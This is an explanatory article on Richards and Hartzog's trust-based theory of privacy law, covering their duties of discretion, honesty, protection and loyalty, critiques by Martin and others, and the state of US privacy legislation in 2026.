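# The Richards–Hartzog Trust Framework for Privacy and AI Law

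## Privacy as a relationship of trust

The Richards–Hartzog trust framework is the theory that privacy law should make the organisations that hold people's data worthy of trust, instead of leaving people to protect themselves. Law professors Neil Richards of Washington University in St. Louis and Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University set it out in *Taking Trust Seriously in Privacy Law* (2016) and restated it in *Privacy's Trust Gap* (2017), a book review for the *Yale Law Journal*. They ask data holders (companies, governments and other bodies that collect, keep or use people's data) for discretion, honesty, protection and loyalty. They have since applied the same ideas to digital platforms and AI systems.

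Richards co-directs the Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine & Law, a joint venture of Washington University's medical and law schools, and Hartzog is a fellow there. The institute is newer than the theory, as the university dedicated it on 12 September 2018, according to Washington University's *Cordell Institute to take on issues of ethics, policy* (2018).

### Notice and choice

In most sectors of the American economy, a company can do a great deal with personal data if it discloses what it does and lets people decline. This rule of thumb, known as notice and choice, grew out of the fair information practices, a code for record-keepers that Cofone (2023), in *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, traces back to 1973. Under most versions of the code, record-keepers should be open about what they collect, let people see and correct their files, keep to stated purposes and guard the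 data. Like the law on most possessions, privacy notices are meant to give people control of their data and let them look after it. In 2012 the White House published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights based on the same principles and reminded consumers that they, too, had responsibilities for protecting their privacy.

Hardly anyone reads privacy notices. Richards and Hartzog cite the Norwegian Consumer Council, which in 2016 downloaded the terms of service and privacy policies for the apps on an average phone. Together they ran to about 250,000 words, which is longer than the New Testament and would take more than a day to read aloud. At a House subcommittee hearing in June 2026, Representative Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he often scrolls quickly through such policies and clicks "yes" automatically, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

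People also have little choice. They must usually accept the company's terms or go without the service, which is hard to do with a bank or a social network that all their friends use. They have even less choice with data brokers, which trade in information about people they have never dealt with, because nobody can opt out of a company they have never heard of. Cofone similarly concludes that people lack both outside options and the information to know what a click means or what risk comes with it.

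Shorter policies and more competition might ease both problems, but Richards and Hartzog think the underlying problem is that governments and large companies build the technology, write the terms and hold the data, while the people whose data they hold may not know these organizations exist. Under those conditions, giving people "control" shifts risk onto them. Someone who gets one of a bewildering number of privacy settings wrong is treated as having chosen the result.

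Richards and Hartzog call this picture of privacy, in which each person guards a private patch alone, "privacy islands", and they trace it partly to an accident of legal history. English and American courts had long protected confidences within relationships. Then in 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published *The Right to Privacy*, which responded to an intrusive press and treated a privacy violation as an injury to an individual. Much American law followed them and overlooked the relationship between a person and whoever holds that person's information. The "trust gap" in the title of Richards and Hartzog's 2017 paper refers to this omission.

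### The argument of 2016

Richards and Hartzog define trust as the willingness to become vulnerable to the actions of others, as a passenger does when boarding a bus or a patient does when describing a symptom. They call it the essential ingredient of friendship, commerce, transport and nearly everything else people do together. They also say that much of modern life takes place within information relationships, which are continuing relationships in which one party entrusts personal information to another. Examples include the relationships between a patient and a doctor, a customer and an internet provider, and a user and a social network. The person who shares the data or relies on the service is the trusting party, and is vulnerable to whoever receives the data or runs the service.

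The definition of trust describes an attitude that people can hold even towards a swindler. Richards and Hartzog warn that a party who feigns trustworthiness and then betrays people can spread a great deal of distrust. So when they write about law promoting trust, they mean law that governs the data holder's conduct, since a rule that only made people feel safer would make matters worse.

Richards and Hartzog next criticize "privacy pessimism", their term for describing privacy only by the harms it prevents. They find three faults in it, one of which is that it looks for "creepy" new practices. Unease is an unreliable sign of a privacy problem because it fades as people get used to a practice and never arises if nobody can see the practice.

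Another fault is the fixation on harm. American courts usually require privacy plaintiffs to show a concrete personal injury before hearing their claims. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, the Supreme Court turned away plaintiffs who feared secret government surveillance, because it found their injury too speculative. Yet a source who suspects that someone is listening stops talking to the journalist, even if nobody can prove the surveillance. A test of individual injury misses the damage to that relationship. Data breaches raise the same difficulty because victims may never be able to put a figure on their loss. Richards and Hartzog would let courts treat the betrayal of trust as a wrong in itself. They compare this approach to promissory estoppel, under which a court may hold someone to a promise because another person relied on it. People who trust a data holder have likewise changed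 their position by exposing themselves.

The remaining fault is the weight that pessimists put on opting out, which leads straight back to the unread policy and the unreal choice.

Richards and Hartzog replace pessimism about privacy with the claim that privacy rules can benefit both sides, because people are more candid with those they trust. A patient who expects the clinic to keep quiet will mention an embarrassing symptom, so the doctor will diagnose better and the clinic will have better records. In *Trusting Big Data Research* (2017), they extend the point to large data sets, predicting that people will disclose more, and more accurately, when they can trust the users of big data. Lawmakers who see privacy only as a burden on innovation miss this benefit because they assume that any gain for the individual is a loss for the company.

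Much of the argument depends on that premise, which is an empirical claim. It fits doctors well, but it is less apt for a company that learns about people by recording what they click and where they go, since such a company needs their presence more than their candour. The 2017 review's examples of good corporate behaviour are similarly limited, because they show companies shielding customers from the state rather than giving up a profitable use of customers' data. Apple refused in 2016 to write software that would let the FBI into a mass shooter's iPhone, Microsoft went to court over warrants for its customers' data, and Google got the government to narrow a subpoena for search records in 2006.

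Richards and Hartzog concede that trust works best where both sides can gain and where they deal with each other repeatedly. It works poorly in one-off transactions and is hard to extend to parties people do not know exist. They suggest that the law might treat data brokers as if a relationship existed, but admit that this takes the theory some way from its core case.

A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or trustee, whom the law requires to act in another person's interest. Clients cannot supervise everything a lawyer does, but fiduciary law makes it reasonable for them to be vulnerable anyway. Richards and Hartzog think customers of internet providers and users of social networks are vulnerable in a similar way. The fair information practices already include confidentiality, transparency and data protection, but Richards and Hartzog think these have become procedures that companies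 complete on the way to extracting data. In their view, trust would give these principles substance, and thinking in terms of trust also brings out the need for another principle, loyalty.

Under notice and choice, a regulator checks whether the company posted a policy and let users opt out. Under the trust theory, the regulator would also check whether the notice was sincere, whether the choice was meaningful, and whether the company had taken the user's interests into account. Richards and Hartzog write that the main effect is to stop the data holder from shifting the risk of loss back onto the trusting party.

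The comparison to fiduciaries remains an analogy. Traditional fiduciary duties can be very demanding, and they could be costly at the scale of a data company. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Richards and Hartzog leave room for duties of loyalty that are substantial but lighter than a trustee's.

Like Richards and Hartzog, the law professor Ari Ezra Waldman had connected privacy to trust, but he was asking which disclosures remain private. *Privacy as Trust* (Waldman, 2015) argues that information shared in a context of trust, such as an intimate picture sent to a partner, stays private, and that the law should protect it against later misuse or wider disclosure. A court would look for such a context in all the circumstances, including the parties' experience of each other, strong overlapping networks and a shared identity.

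Waldman uses trust to decide what is private, while Richards and Hartzog use it to decide how a data holder must behave. The two approaches lead to different results for a company that people distrust but cannot avoid. Under Waldman's test, there would seem to be little trust, and so perhaps little privacy to protect. Richards and Hartzog would see even more reason to impose the duties on that company.

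### The dispute over obfuscation

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, professors at New York University, start from much the same diagnosis of unequal power in *Obfuscation: A User's Guide for Privacy and Protest* (2015), but give different advice. They recommend obfuscation, which means deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. Their standard military example is chaff, the strips that aircraft drop to fill an enemy's radar screen with false echoes. A digital example is TrackMeNot, a tool Nissenbaum helped develop, which automatically sends a flood of made-up queries to a search engine. The user's real queries, such as one about a medical symptom, are then mixed with many fake ones, which makes the search engine's profile of the user much less useful.

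In their 2017 review, Richards and Hartzog first consider obfuscation as something a person can do alone, and find that it mostly depends on trusting others. Someone who installs TrackMeNot relies on its developers to have built what they describe, and a user who misunderstands such a tool may take risks because they believe it hides more than it does. Other techniques require cooperation. People who swap grocery loyalty cards or SIM cards to obscure their shopping and movements may have to trust one another with identifying information. In one of the book's examples, gladiators shouted that they were Spartacus, but they could just as easily have pointed at him. The weak, whom Brunton and Nissenbaum most want to help, are also likely to be the least able to inspect code or choose reliable allies.

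That is a fair objection to the idea of obfuscation as solitary self-defence. It shows that obfuscators still need to trust someone, but not that they are no better off. A person who relies on a tool's developers has at least chosen them, and the developers may have no use for the data, whereas few people can say either of a search engine.

The larger objection is that obfuscation damages relationships. It comes from distrust and, Richards and Hartzog argue, creates more of it. They discuss "Bayesian flooding", in which a Facebook user fills a profile with so many invented life events that the company cannot target advertisements accurately. The profile also becomes useless to the user's friends, and soon to the user. Giving false information to doctors and lenders would do people more serious harm. Richards and Hartzog therefore think the tactic suits relationships that a person can do without,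 or cases where there is no relationship at all, as with a data broker or a spying state. Elsewhere they call it "second-best" privacy, which people have to secure for themselves because nobody has provided anything better. First-best privacy would come from legal rules and social norms that reward trustworthy data holders and punish disloyal ones, along with real limits on government surveillance.

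They add that the powerful can obfuscate too. Police have sent false signals to make drivers' radar detectors report a speed trap, and companies draft privacy policies that obscure what they do with data. Neil Chilson (2018) makes a similar point in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a separate review of the same book, using the book's example of automated Twitter accounts that drowned out Russian protesters' hashtags in 2011. Chilson disagrees with the trust theory about business, however, arguing that commercial data collection brings consumers enormous benefits and that markets and existing regulation already restrain the abuses. Chilson therefore considers the case for obfuscation strongest against governments.

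Brunton and Nissenbaum could accept much of this. They present obfuscation as one tool in a larger set of privacy practices, and they write that it does not replace governance, business conduct or better technology. They expect that society will eventually settle the hard questions about stockpiling personal data through law, but they see reason not to wait, because law moves slowly and companies and government bodies resist whatever momentum it gathers. "The rate of progress doesn't inspire great optimism," they conclude. Richards and Hartzog agree that the law moves slowly and that obfuscation is far better than resignation for people with no other options, but they reject the inference that anyone should stop treating law as the main remedy.

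### How fast the law has moved

In 2017 Richards and Hartzog could point to successes in protecting privacy. The Supreme Court had required police to get a warrant before using thermal imaging on a house, putting a GPS tracker on a car or searching the phone of someone under arrest. California had passed a law requiring a warrant for emails, cloud documents and phone metadata. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, had secured consent decrees against many of the largest internet companies, and European rules had begun to affect what American companies did with data.

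The list is respectable, but much of it concerns the police, and Brunton and Nissenbaum's doubt was at least as much about companies. For commercial data, the FTC had a general power over unfair and deceptive practices. Deception cases hold a company to what it told people, so they tend to enforce the notice and leave the rest of notice and choice unchanged. Richards and Hartzog urged Congress to pass a baseline privacy law for commercial data, as other industrial democracies had done.

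Nearly ten years later, Congress has not passed a general privacy statute. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), citing a tracker kept by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts 49 distinct federal privacy proposals in the current Congress by September 2026. Two had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act, both much narrower than a general statute. At the federal level, Brunton and Nissenbaum's pessimism has so far proved more accurate than their reviewers' hope.

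Twenty-two states have data privacy laws, and some go well beyond notice and choice. Maryland protects its residents against the sale of their sensitive data, and Californians can have their data deleted from all data brokers in one step, as Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey pointed out at a June 2026 hearing that Roll Call covered. These protections are roughly what Richards and Hartzog predicted law could provide, though they depend on where a person lives.

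They also worried that self-help would keep attention on the individual and undermine legal reform. Little evidence since then supports this. Captain Compliance describes two unresolved disputes in Congress, over whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. Neither has much to do with people running TrackMeNot, and someone can feed false queries to a search engine while campaigning for a better statute.

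The main House privacy bill of 2026, the SECURE Data Act, would leave most of Richards and Hartzog's complaint about notice and choice unresolved. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, describe it as the first major federal consumer privacy bill in years. LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) listed it as still in committee in late August. The bill would let people delete and correct their data and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising, and it would require consent before a company processes sensitive data. It would also limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes the company has disclosed. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the subcommittee that companies could therefore do as they pleased once they had disclosed it in a privacy policy that few people read and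 no consumer can change. The bill would override state laws on the same subjects, including Maryland's ban.

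## Discretion, honesty and protection

A hypothetical case helps in weighing Fitzgerald's complaint that companies may do as they please once they have disclosed it. A sleep-tracking app uses a phone's microphone and motion sensor to record when people fall asleep, how often they wake and whether they snore. One sentence on page nineteen of its forty-page privacy policy discloses that the company shares sleep data with advertisers. A user who has been sleeping badly taps "agree" and soon sees advertisements for sedatives. A year later, hackers copy the company's database, including every night the user has recorded.

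Under notice and choice, this user has little to complain about, because the company disclosed the sharing and the user could have declined by not using the app. The breach adds little to the complaint unless the company promised better security in its policy than it had.

Those judgements are procedural, since they depend on whether the company published a document and the user clicked to accept it. A substantive rule would limit what the company may do with the data afterwards. Three of the duties that Richards and Hartzog propose turn existing privacy principles into substantive rules: confidentiality becomes discretion, transparency becomes honesty, and data security becomes protection.

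### Discretion

American courts have never fully embraced a duty of confidentiality for information that people disclose within relationships, so a company that hasn't promised confidentiality seldom owes it. Richards and Hartzog would make confidentiality the default, and a discreet data holder would not disclose data in ways contrary to the person's interests or expectations. The sleep company would need to justify sharing a record even if the user had never objected.

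Discretion differs from secrecy, which ends as soon as a second person knows. In 2010 a New York judge wrote that privacy on social media was "wishful thinking", because users share their information voluntarily. Under the third-party doctrine in constitutional law, as Richards and Hartzog described it in 2017, people similarly lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company, even one they trust. On this view, the sleep app's user gave up their privacy on the first night, when the recording reached the company's servers. Discretion only starts to matter at that point, because the company now has information it could disclose.

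Discretion also differs from a right to control one's data. Alan Westin's influential 1967 definition described privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. A company can respect that control by obeying the user's settings. Discretion is stricter because it requires the company to behave well even towards users who never open the settings, but looser because it allows some sharing without permission. For example, few users would be surprised or worse off if the sleep company stored its records with a cloud provider that kept them confidential.

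The sale to advertisers fails the test because people use the app to learn about their own sleep, and they neither expect nor benefit from an advertiser learning that they have insomnia. If the company needs advertising to keep the app free, it could show the sedative advertisements itself without telling the advertiser who saw them. This would satisfy discretion, though perhaps not loyalty.

The definition has two weaknesses. The first is that expectations can fall. Once everyone assumes that apps sell data, a sale no longer surprises anybody, and the definition then has to rely mainly on its reference to the person's interests. The second weakness is the word "default". Discussing Facebook, Richards and Hartzog say that discretion would mean never selling data to third parties, "at least by default". If a click is enough to lift the default, people can again agree to sales under policies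 they have not read.

For enforcement, Richards and Hartzog suggest that courts revive the tort of breach of confidentiality, or that the FTC treat indiscreet practices as unfair. The sleep case illustrates a problem with the FTC route. Under the federal statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if the benefits do not outweigh it. The sleep company would argue that a few sedative advertisements injure nobody and that the user could have read page nineteen. The trust theory is meant to avoid these arguments about harm and choice.

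### Honesty

Page nineteen of the privacy policy accurately says that advertisers receive users' sleep data, and any lawyer who looked for this disclosure would find it. That is enough for transparency, which only requires the information to be available. Honesty, as Richards and Hartzog define it, makes the data holder responsible for being understood. If hardly any users know that advertisers receive their sleep data, the company has failed to meet that responsibility, however complete its policy is. Adding ten more pages of accurate detail would make the policy more transparent but probably less honest, because users would be less likely to understand it.

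People get most of their beliefs about an app from sources other than its privacy policy. Richards and Hartzog point out that users build a mental model of a technology from what its developers tell them, what they already know and the design itself. They are discussing obfuscation tools, but the point applies equally to a sleep app whose opening screen shows a padlock. An honest company would have to correct the impression that the padlock gives. Richards and Hartzog describe a trend in this direction at the FTC, towards making data collectors responsible for ensuring that consumers' expectations match reality.

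In a *Washington Post* piece, Richards asks companies to be honest about the risks of their data practices as well as the practices themselves. The sleep company would have to tell users that a nightly record can reveal illness or drinking, and that hackers might steal it. After the breach, it would have to tell them what the hackers took, because honesty in the 2017 review also includes better notice of breaches.

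It is less clear how to measure compliance. An obligation to be understood sounds like a test of results, which a regulator could apply by asking a sample of users who receives their sleep data. But Richards and Hartzog say a regulator should ask whether the notice was "sincere and reasonable", which sounds like a test of effort. The difference matters when practices are too complicated to explain. If the app's data passes through dozens of advertising firms, users might still be baffled by a sincere description of the arrangement. Under a test of results, the company would have to simplify the arrangement as well as the notice.

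Honesty can also leave a company's data practices unchanged. Suppose the app opened with a plain sentence saying it gives sleep records to advertisers, and the user understood it and carried on. The company would have been honest, but the advertisers would still have the records. Richards similarly criticizes companies that are transparent but do not embrace the reforms people need.

### Protection

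The breach does not prove that the company broke its duty, though most people would call it a privacy failure. Richards and Hartzog ask a protective data holder to secure data against third parties and to do "everything within reason" to prevent hacks and breaches. They give no formula for what is reasonable, but on an ordinary reading it would depend on how sensitive the data is, how likely an attack is and what the precautions cost. The company failed in its duty if the hackers got in because it had ignored a free software update for six months, but probably not if they used a flaw that nobody knew about and the company had otherwise taken sound precautions.

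A reasonable precaution also has to work for the people who use the product. Richards and Hartzog note that people choose weak passwords, reuse them and forget them. A company that knows this and still relies on users' passwords alone has shifted a security problem onto the people least able to solve it.

Richards and Hartzog also suggest that companies might collect less data than they could, or limit how long they store it and how easily anyone can search it. The sleep app could work out each night's totals on the phone and delete the sound recording by morning, so that hackers would find a table of bedtimes instead of a year of bedroom audio.

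Protection requires less legal change than discretion or honesty. By 2017 the FTC's consent decrees typically required companies to set up comprehensive privacy and security programmes, and in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015) a federal appeals court had reaffirmed the agency's authority over information security. Richards and Hartzog mainly want companies to face greater liability for breaches. In their article on big data, they write that commitments backed by law would help make companies as vulnerable to people as people are to them. Liability for breaches creates some of that vulnerability, because a company has to pay when records leak.

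However, the duty of protection is aimed at outside threats. If the hackers had failed and the company had sent its records to advertisers over an encrypted connection, under a carefully drafted contract, its security would have been excellent but it would still have been misusing the data. Discretion covers that case, but not the case of a company that keeps the records to itself and uses them to offer expensive subscriptions at three in the morning to people who have not slept. If the company openly admits the practice, only loyalty would rule it out, because the company has disclosed no records to outsiders, deceived nobody and lost no data.

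### Where the duties run out

Richards and Hartzog admit that their framework is limited in one-off transactions, which they compare to one-night stands. If a traveller installs the sleep app for a single night and deletes it the next morning, the company has no future custom from them to protect. Online marketplaces such as Airbnb deal with this by having strangers rate each other, so that a single stay affects later ones. Ratings work less well for data, because the traveller cannot see what the company does with it.

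This limit applies to trust as a business incentive more than to the legal duties. A statute could require the same discretion towards a one-night user as towards a subscriber of ten years. But the company would have no business reason of its own to comply in the case of the one-night user, so the regulator would have to do more.

Misplaced trust is harder to fix. A company with a friendly opening screen and a reassuring padlock icon may collect more intimate data than an obviously shady one, and do more damage when it betrays people. It has broken the duty of honesty, but someone has to discover the breach, and users are badly placed to do so.

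Personal data also reaches companies that people do not know exist. Data brokers usually get their information from sources more directly connected to the person, such as social media and government records. Suppose one of the sleep app's advertising partners is a broker that combines the sleep record with the user's grocery purchases and sells an insurer a list of probable insomniacs. The user has never heard of the broker and never decided to trust it.

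Richards and Hartzog propose a remedy they call a "constructive information relationship" between a person and any big company that deals heavily in data about them. In law, "constructive" describes something treated as existing whether or not it does in fact. A data broker would therefore owe a person all the duties of a trusted company, even though that person had never placed any trust in it.

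The duties fit data brokers unevenly. Protection applies easily, since anyone who holds a database can secure it. Honesty is awkward for a firm that has no contact with the people it would have to inform. Discretion, applied literally, would end much of the business, because brokers sell people's data to third parties. That may be the right result, but it is a much larger step than holding a sleep app to the standards of a good doctor. The duties would also need a different justification. Richards and Hartzog usually argue that a company owes something to people because they made themselves vulnerable by relying on it. The people in a broker's database never relied on it, so its duties would have to rest on its power over them. The same problem arises for people whose words and pictures companies scrape to train AI systems, "as though all accessible human information is theirs for the taking",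 as Hartzog (2023) put it in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The law could also apply earlier, holding the app to its own duty of discretion before the data reaches a broker. A sleep company that didn't share its records with brokers would keep the user off the insurer's list. But it couldn't prevent the use of the grocery purchases or of records that brokers already hold.

### Martin's objection

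Kirsten Martin (2019), in *Privacy Governance for Institutional Trust*, argues that the emphasis on relationships misses how the online market works. Firms with no relationship to consumers do most of the combining and reselling of their data, and news, arts and sports websites carry 25 third-party trackers on average. People therefore need what Martin calls institutional trust, a belief that the system will deal with bad actors even when they know nothing about the particular firm. Martin gives the example of a daughter who split her hand at a basketball tournament. Within minutes she and her parent were at a hospital a stranger had recommended, which they trusted because they trusted hospitals in general.

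Martin would treat privacy violations like insider trading. The American securities regulator punishes insider trading because it undermines investors' confidence in the market, and the regulator does not have to show that a particular investor lost money. Penalties for privacy violations would likewise aim to curb bad behaviour and keep people's trust in the market, rather than compensate individuals for specific harms.

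Three studies support the argument. In the first, 781 people in three groups considered 27 things that a data broker might do with a detailed profile of them. One group rated whether each use was appropriate, another whether it would benefit them, and the third whether it would benefit a larger community, all on a scale from −100 to +100. The average ratings were about −21, −16 and −14.

For the second study, Martin ran four surveys with 1,988 respondents in total. Each person read forty short descriptions of a data broker and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied at random in how the broker used the data, how long it kept the data and what safeguard it had. Some respondents read about brokers that specialized in one use and others about general ones. The table shows how many points the main changes added to or subtracted from the trust rating.

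| Change in the description | Specialized broker | General broker |
|---|---|---|
| *Use of the data, compared with placing advertisements* | | |
| Preventing credit card fraud | +24.9 | +19.2 |
| Academic research | +20.4 | +13.5 |
| Choosing search results in an online shop | +3.5 | +6.4 |
| Finding customers for a for-profit university | −11.7 | −11.9 |
| *Safeguard, compared with a privacy notice* | | |
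| Summarizing data so that it identifies nobody | +12.3 | +7.6 |
| Audit by an accounting firm | +9.7 | +6.9 |
| Certified data professional | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Review board | +3.4 | +1.6 |

Every safeguard did better than a notice, as Richards and Hartzog would expect. How the data was used mattered more than any safeguard, and Martin likens safeguards on an objectionable use to lipstick on a pig. This favours a duty like discretion, which restricts where data goes, over a law that requires only better notices or tighter security.

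The surveys also asked whether people trusted websites in general. Respondents who had not read the descriptions averaged +12.4, while the four groups who had read them averaged between −19.5 and −22.6. The drop is large, but these groups had read forty descriptions of data brokers in a row, and Martin measured their trust immediately afterwards. The result also poses a problem for the view that honesty builds trust, because these people became less trusting when they learned what brokers do.

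In the third study, 1,014 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, played a game. In each round a player received 30 cents and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If the player passed it on, it grew to 90 cents, which the partner could split equally or keep. Among the quarter of players with the least trust in websites, 62% passed the money in the first round, compared with 78% of the quarter with the most. Martin concludes that institutional trust affects people's willingness to deal with a stranger. But the experiment did not assign people their level of trust, and those who trust websites may be more trusting of everyone.

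All of this measures whether people feel trust, but Richards and Hartzog want companies to deserve it. In the second study, respondents trusted a broker equally whether its safeguard came from regulation or from competition, and Martin infers that an industry solution might work as well as a legal one. But respondents judged a one-line description of an audit, which would have read the same if the audit were lax.

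The constructive relationship answers part of Martin's objection, since it would bind firms that consumers have never heard of. But if the insurer turns down the sleep app's user, the user still cannot tell which of many firms passed on the record, which makes a duty owed to them personally hard to enforce. A regulator policing the whole market could investigate without waiting for a victim to come forward. Richards and Hartzog's framework could accommodate this, because they would give the FTC more power and they describe privacy as a building block for society as a whole. Martin presents market rules as supplementing duties within relationships, much as hospital standards supplement a doctor's duty to a patient.

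The two approaches differ on uses of data that help the public more than the person concerned. Martin would accept some of these, and fraud prevention was the most trusted use in the surveys. But a broker that flags someone as a likely fraudster protects other cardholders and harms that person, who may be innocent. A duty owed separately to each individual does not settle whose interests the broker should put first.

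## Loyalty and the case against self-dealing

The sleep company is self-dealing when it offers expensive subscriptions to sleepless users at three in the morning. Self-dealing means using a position of trust to benefit oneself at the trusting party's expense. Users recorded their sleep to improve it, and the company uses the recordings to find the hour when they are least able to refuse an offer.

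Richards and Hartzog proposed in 2016 that loyalty become a new foundational principle of privacy law. The fair information practices did not specify whose interests a data holder should put first. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* reduces American privacy law to three commands: do not lie, do not harm, and follow the fair information practices. The sleep company can argue that it has obeyed all three. Its offer is truthful, the cost is modest and avoidable, and the user accepted the privacy policy.

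Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter, but Richards and Hartzog think it also misses self-dealing. One of its grounds for processing data, "legitimate interests", lets a company privately weigh its own interests against its customers'. And because the GDPR regulates personal data, it can miss manipulation through screen design, such as an offer whose decline button reads "no thanks, I hate free stuff!"

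### What loyalty requires

In their 2017 review, Richards and Hartzog called loyalty the most fundamental of the four duties. They defined it as putting people's interests ahead of the data holder's short-term gain, and said a loyal company would avoid "unreasonable self-dealing". The words "short-term" and "unreasonable" left companies a good deal of room to serve their own interests.

The 2022 article dropped both words and extended the duty to cover design as well as data. Data holders would have to act in the best interests of people who expose their data and online experiences to them, but only to the extent of that exposure. A dating app, for example, would have to look after its users' well-being in the matches it suggests and the data it collects, but not in unrelated matters such as their dental hygiene.

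In *Legislating Data Loyalty*, Hartzog and Richards (2022) frame the duty of loyalty as a prohibition on organizations processing data or designing technologies in ways that conflict with trusting parties' best interests. The prohibition stops a company from working against people but does not require it to help them, as a duty to act in their best interests could. Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2023) chose the prohibition for their model state statute in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* and called it "a negative duty not to betray".

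Under the model statute, a company may profit from people's data until its benefits are out of proportion to the risks those people bear. The authors quote this test in two versions, one requiring a "disproportionate" allocation of benefits and the other a "significantly disproportionate" one. The second version would give companies' lawyers room to argue about whether a disproportion is significant.

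### Obedience, care and fiduciary duty

Lawyers show loyalty largely through obedience. They give advice but must ultimately follow their clients' wishes, even mistaken ones. The trustee of a teenage orphan, by contrast, may refuse to spend the trust's money on sports cars and sneakers. Richards and Hartzog want data holders to behave more like the trustee, because few people understand the technology well enough to give meaningful instructions, and companies design the screens on which people give them. If loyalty meant obedience, a click on "I agree" would count as an instruction, and the framework would bring back notice and choice.

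Richards and Hartzog would have companies obey users in clear cases, such as when a user presses "delete". A company that secretly keeps the data for its own use is disloyal. But an email service might still be loyal if it briefly keeps a deleted message in case the user pressed the button by mistake.

Richards and Hartzog admit that this approach is somewhat paternalistic. They expect people's informed wishes to conflict with their best interests only rarely, because people seldom have specific intentions about their data. That is plausible for an obscure privacy setting, but less plausible for an insomniac who asks for late-night offers and knows why they arrive. Under the 2023 model statute, the insomniac's consent would not make a disloyal practice lawful, just as consumers cannot consent to unsafe food.

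A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. Richards and Hartzog support such a duty but think it would miss much self-dealing. Victims of identity theft often cannot prove which breach exposed their data, and a company that harms millions of customers slightly can dismiss each injury as trivial. A duty of loyalty targets the company's conflict of interest, so it can apply even when nobody has suffered a measurable loss.

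The proposed duty is also lighter than a traditional trustee's. Trustees generally may not buy trust property for themselves even at a fair price, while the model statute allows self-interested conduct that does not work against the trusting party. Richards and Hartzog would make the duty proportional to a company's power. The largest technology companies, big data brokers and platforms such as Uber would owe it in full. Courts could impose it case by case on any other company that had invited people's trust and controlled their data and online experience, if those people had made themselves vulnerable by trusting it.

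### How the duty would work as law

Legislators would first enact the general duty as a catch-all, then add specific duties in five areas. The model statute shows what these might contain:

- **Collection:** A company could collect only the data strictly necessary for the service a person requested or for a legitimate interest that is not disloyal.
- **Personalization:** It could not target advertisements disloyally.
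- **Gatekeeping:** It would have to bind anyone who received the data to the same rules by contract.
- **Influencing:** It could not use unfair, deceptive or abusive designs.
- **Mediation:** It would need reasonable safeguards where its service brings users into contact with one another.

The sleep company's offers would probably count as abusive influencing. This part of the model is based on the law governing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which can stop financial firms from taking unreasonable advantage of consumers who cannot protect their interests.

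Richards and Hartzog also propose rebuttable presumptions. American law usually allows data processing unless a rule forbids it, but lawmakers could presume that certain practices are disloyal. If they presumed this about timing sales offers by signs of sleeplessness, a company that did so would have to justify the practice to a regulator, a review board or a court. A court could use the "entire fairness" test from corporate law, which would weigh the costs and benefits to each side, people's expectations and the difference in power. HIPAA, the federal health privacy rule, already does something similar. It lets hospitals use patients' data for treatment, payment and running the health system, but sets strict requirements for consent to other uses.

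The general duty would also guide the interpretation of other privacy rules. Under the SECURE Data Act, for example, the sleep company could disclose "personalized offers" as a purpose and argue that it needs an hourly record of each user's sleep to make them. A judge applying the duty of loyalty would ask whether this processing served the users. Richards and Hartzog tell companies that are in doubt to "be loyal to those who trusted you with their exposure".

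### A social network paid by advertisers

The 2017 review applies the idea of loyalty to Facebook, whose users pay nothing. Critics had argued that the company's real customers were therefore the advertisers, and that it delivered its users to them. Richards and Hartzog thought that honesty, discretion and better security would increase trust in Facebook, but that only loyalty would settle whom it was supposed to serve. To be loyal, Facebook would have to put its users ahead of its own short- and medium-term interests.

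Suppose the network discovers that people scroll for longer after a recent break-up when they see their former partner's holiday photographs, so it shows them more of these photographs and sells more advertising. This would be disloyal even if the network gave advertisers no data and described the practice accurately in its policy, because it gains revenue by prolonging its users' distress. The model statute explicitly counts lost attention as a loss.

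The network could use the same data loyally by hiding the photographs. In the 2022 article, Richards and Hartzog describe a similar choice in Google's early history, relying on the work of the scholar Shoshana Zuboff. Google first used records of people's searches to improve the search engine for them, and later to target advertisements.

In 2017 Richards and Hartzog expected loyalty to benefit both users and companies in the long run, because users would invest more in a network they could trust. That may happen if users can leave for a better network, but a network that all their friends use may profit from disloyalty for years. By 2022 Richards and Hartzog accepted that a duty of loyalty could reduce companies' profits.

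### Betrayal as a legal injury

In 2017, Richards and Hartzog proposed letting victims of data breaches sue for the betrayal itself. Such suits would have to meet the federal courts' requirement of a concrete injury. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court said that a "bare procedural violation" of a statute was not enough. It asked whether an intangible injury was closely related to one that English or American courts had traditionally recognized. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court tightened the requirement and limited Congress's ability to create new injuries.

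*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* answers that courts have treated betrayal as an injury for hundreds of years by enforcing fiduciaries' duties of loyalty. Richards and Hartzog therefore conclude that a breach of data loyalty would satisfy the Court's test "under its express terms". The injury would be the damage to the relationship, and plaintiffs would not have to prove that they had lost money or suffered distress.

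The history supports them, but their conclusion is too confident. Courts developed this law for people such as trustees and agents, and a social network would argue that it is neither. Judges would have to decide whether the relationship was close enough to the traditional ones. They might find that it was for a cloud service that stores someone's private papers, but not for a website that person visited once. Richards and Hartzog themselves write that *TransUnion* seems to cast doubt on Congress's power to create new private remedies for privacy wrongs.

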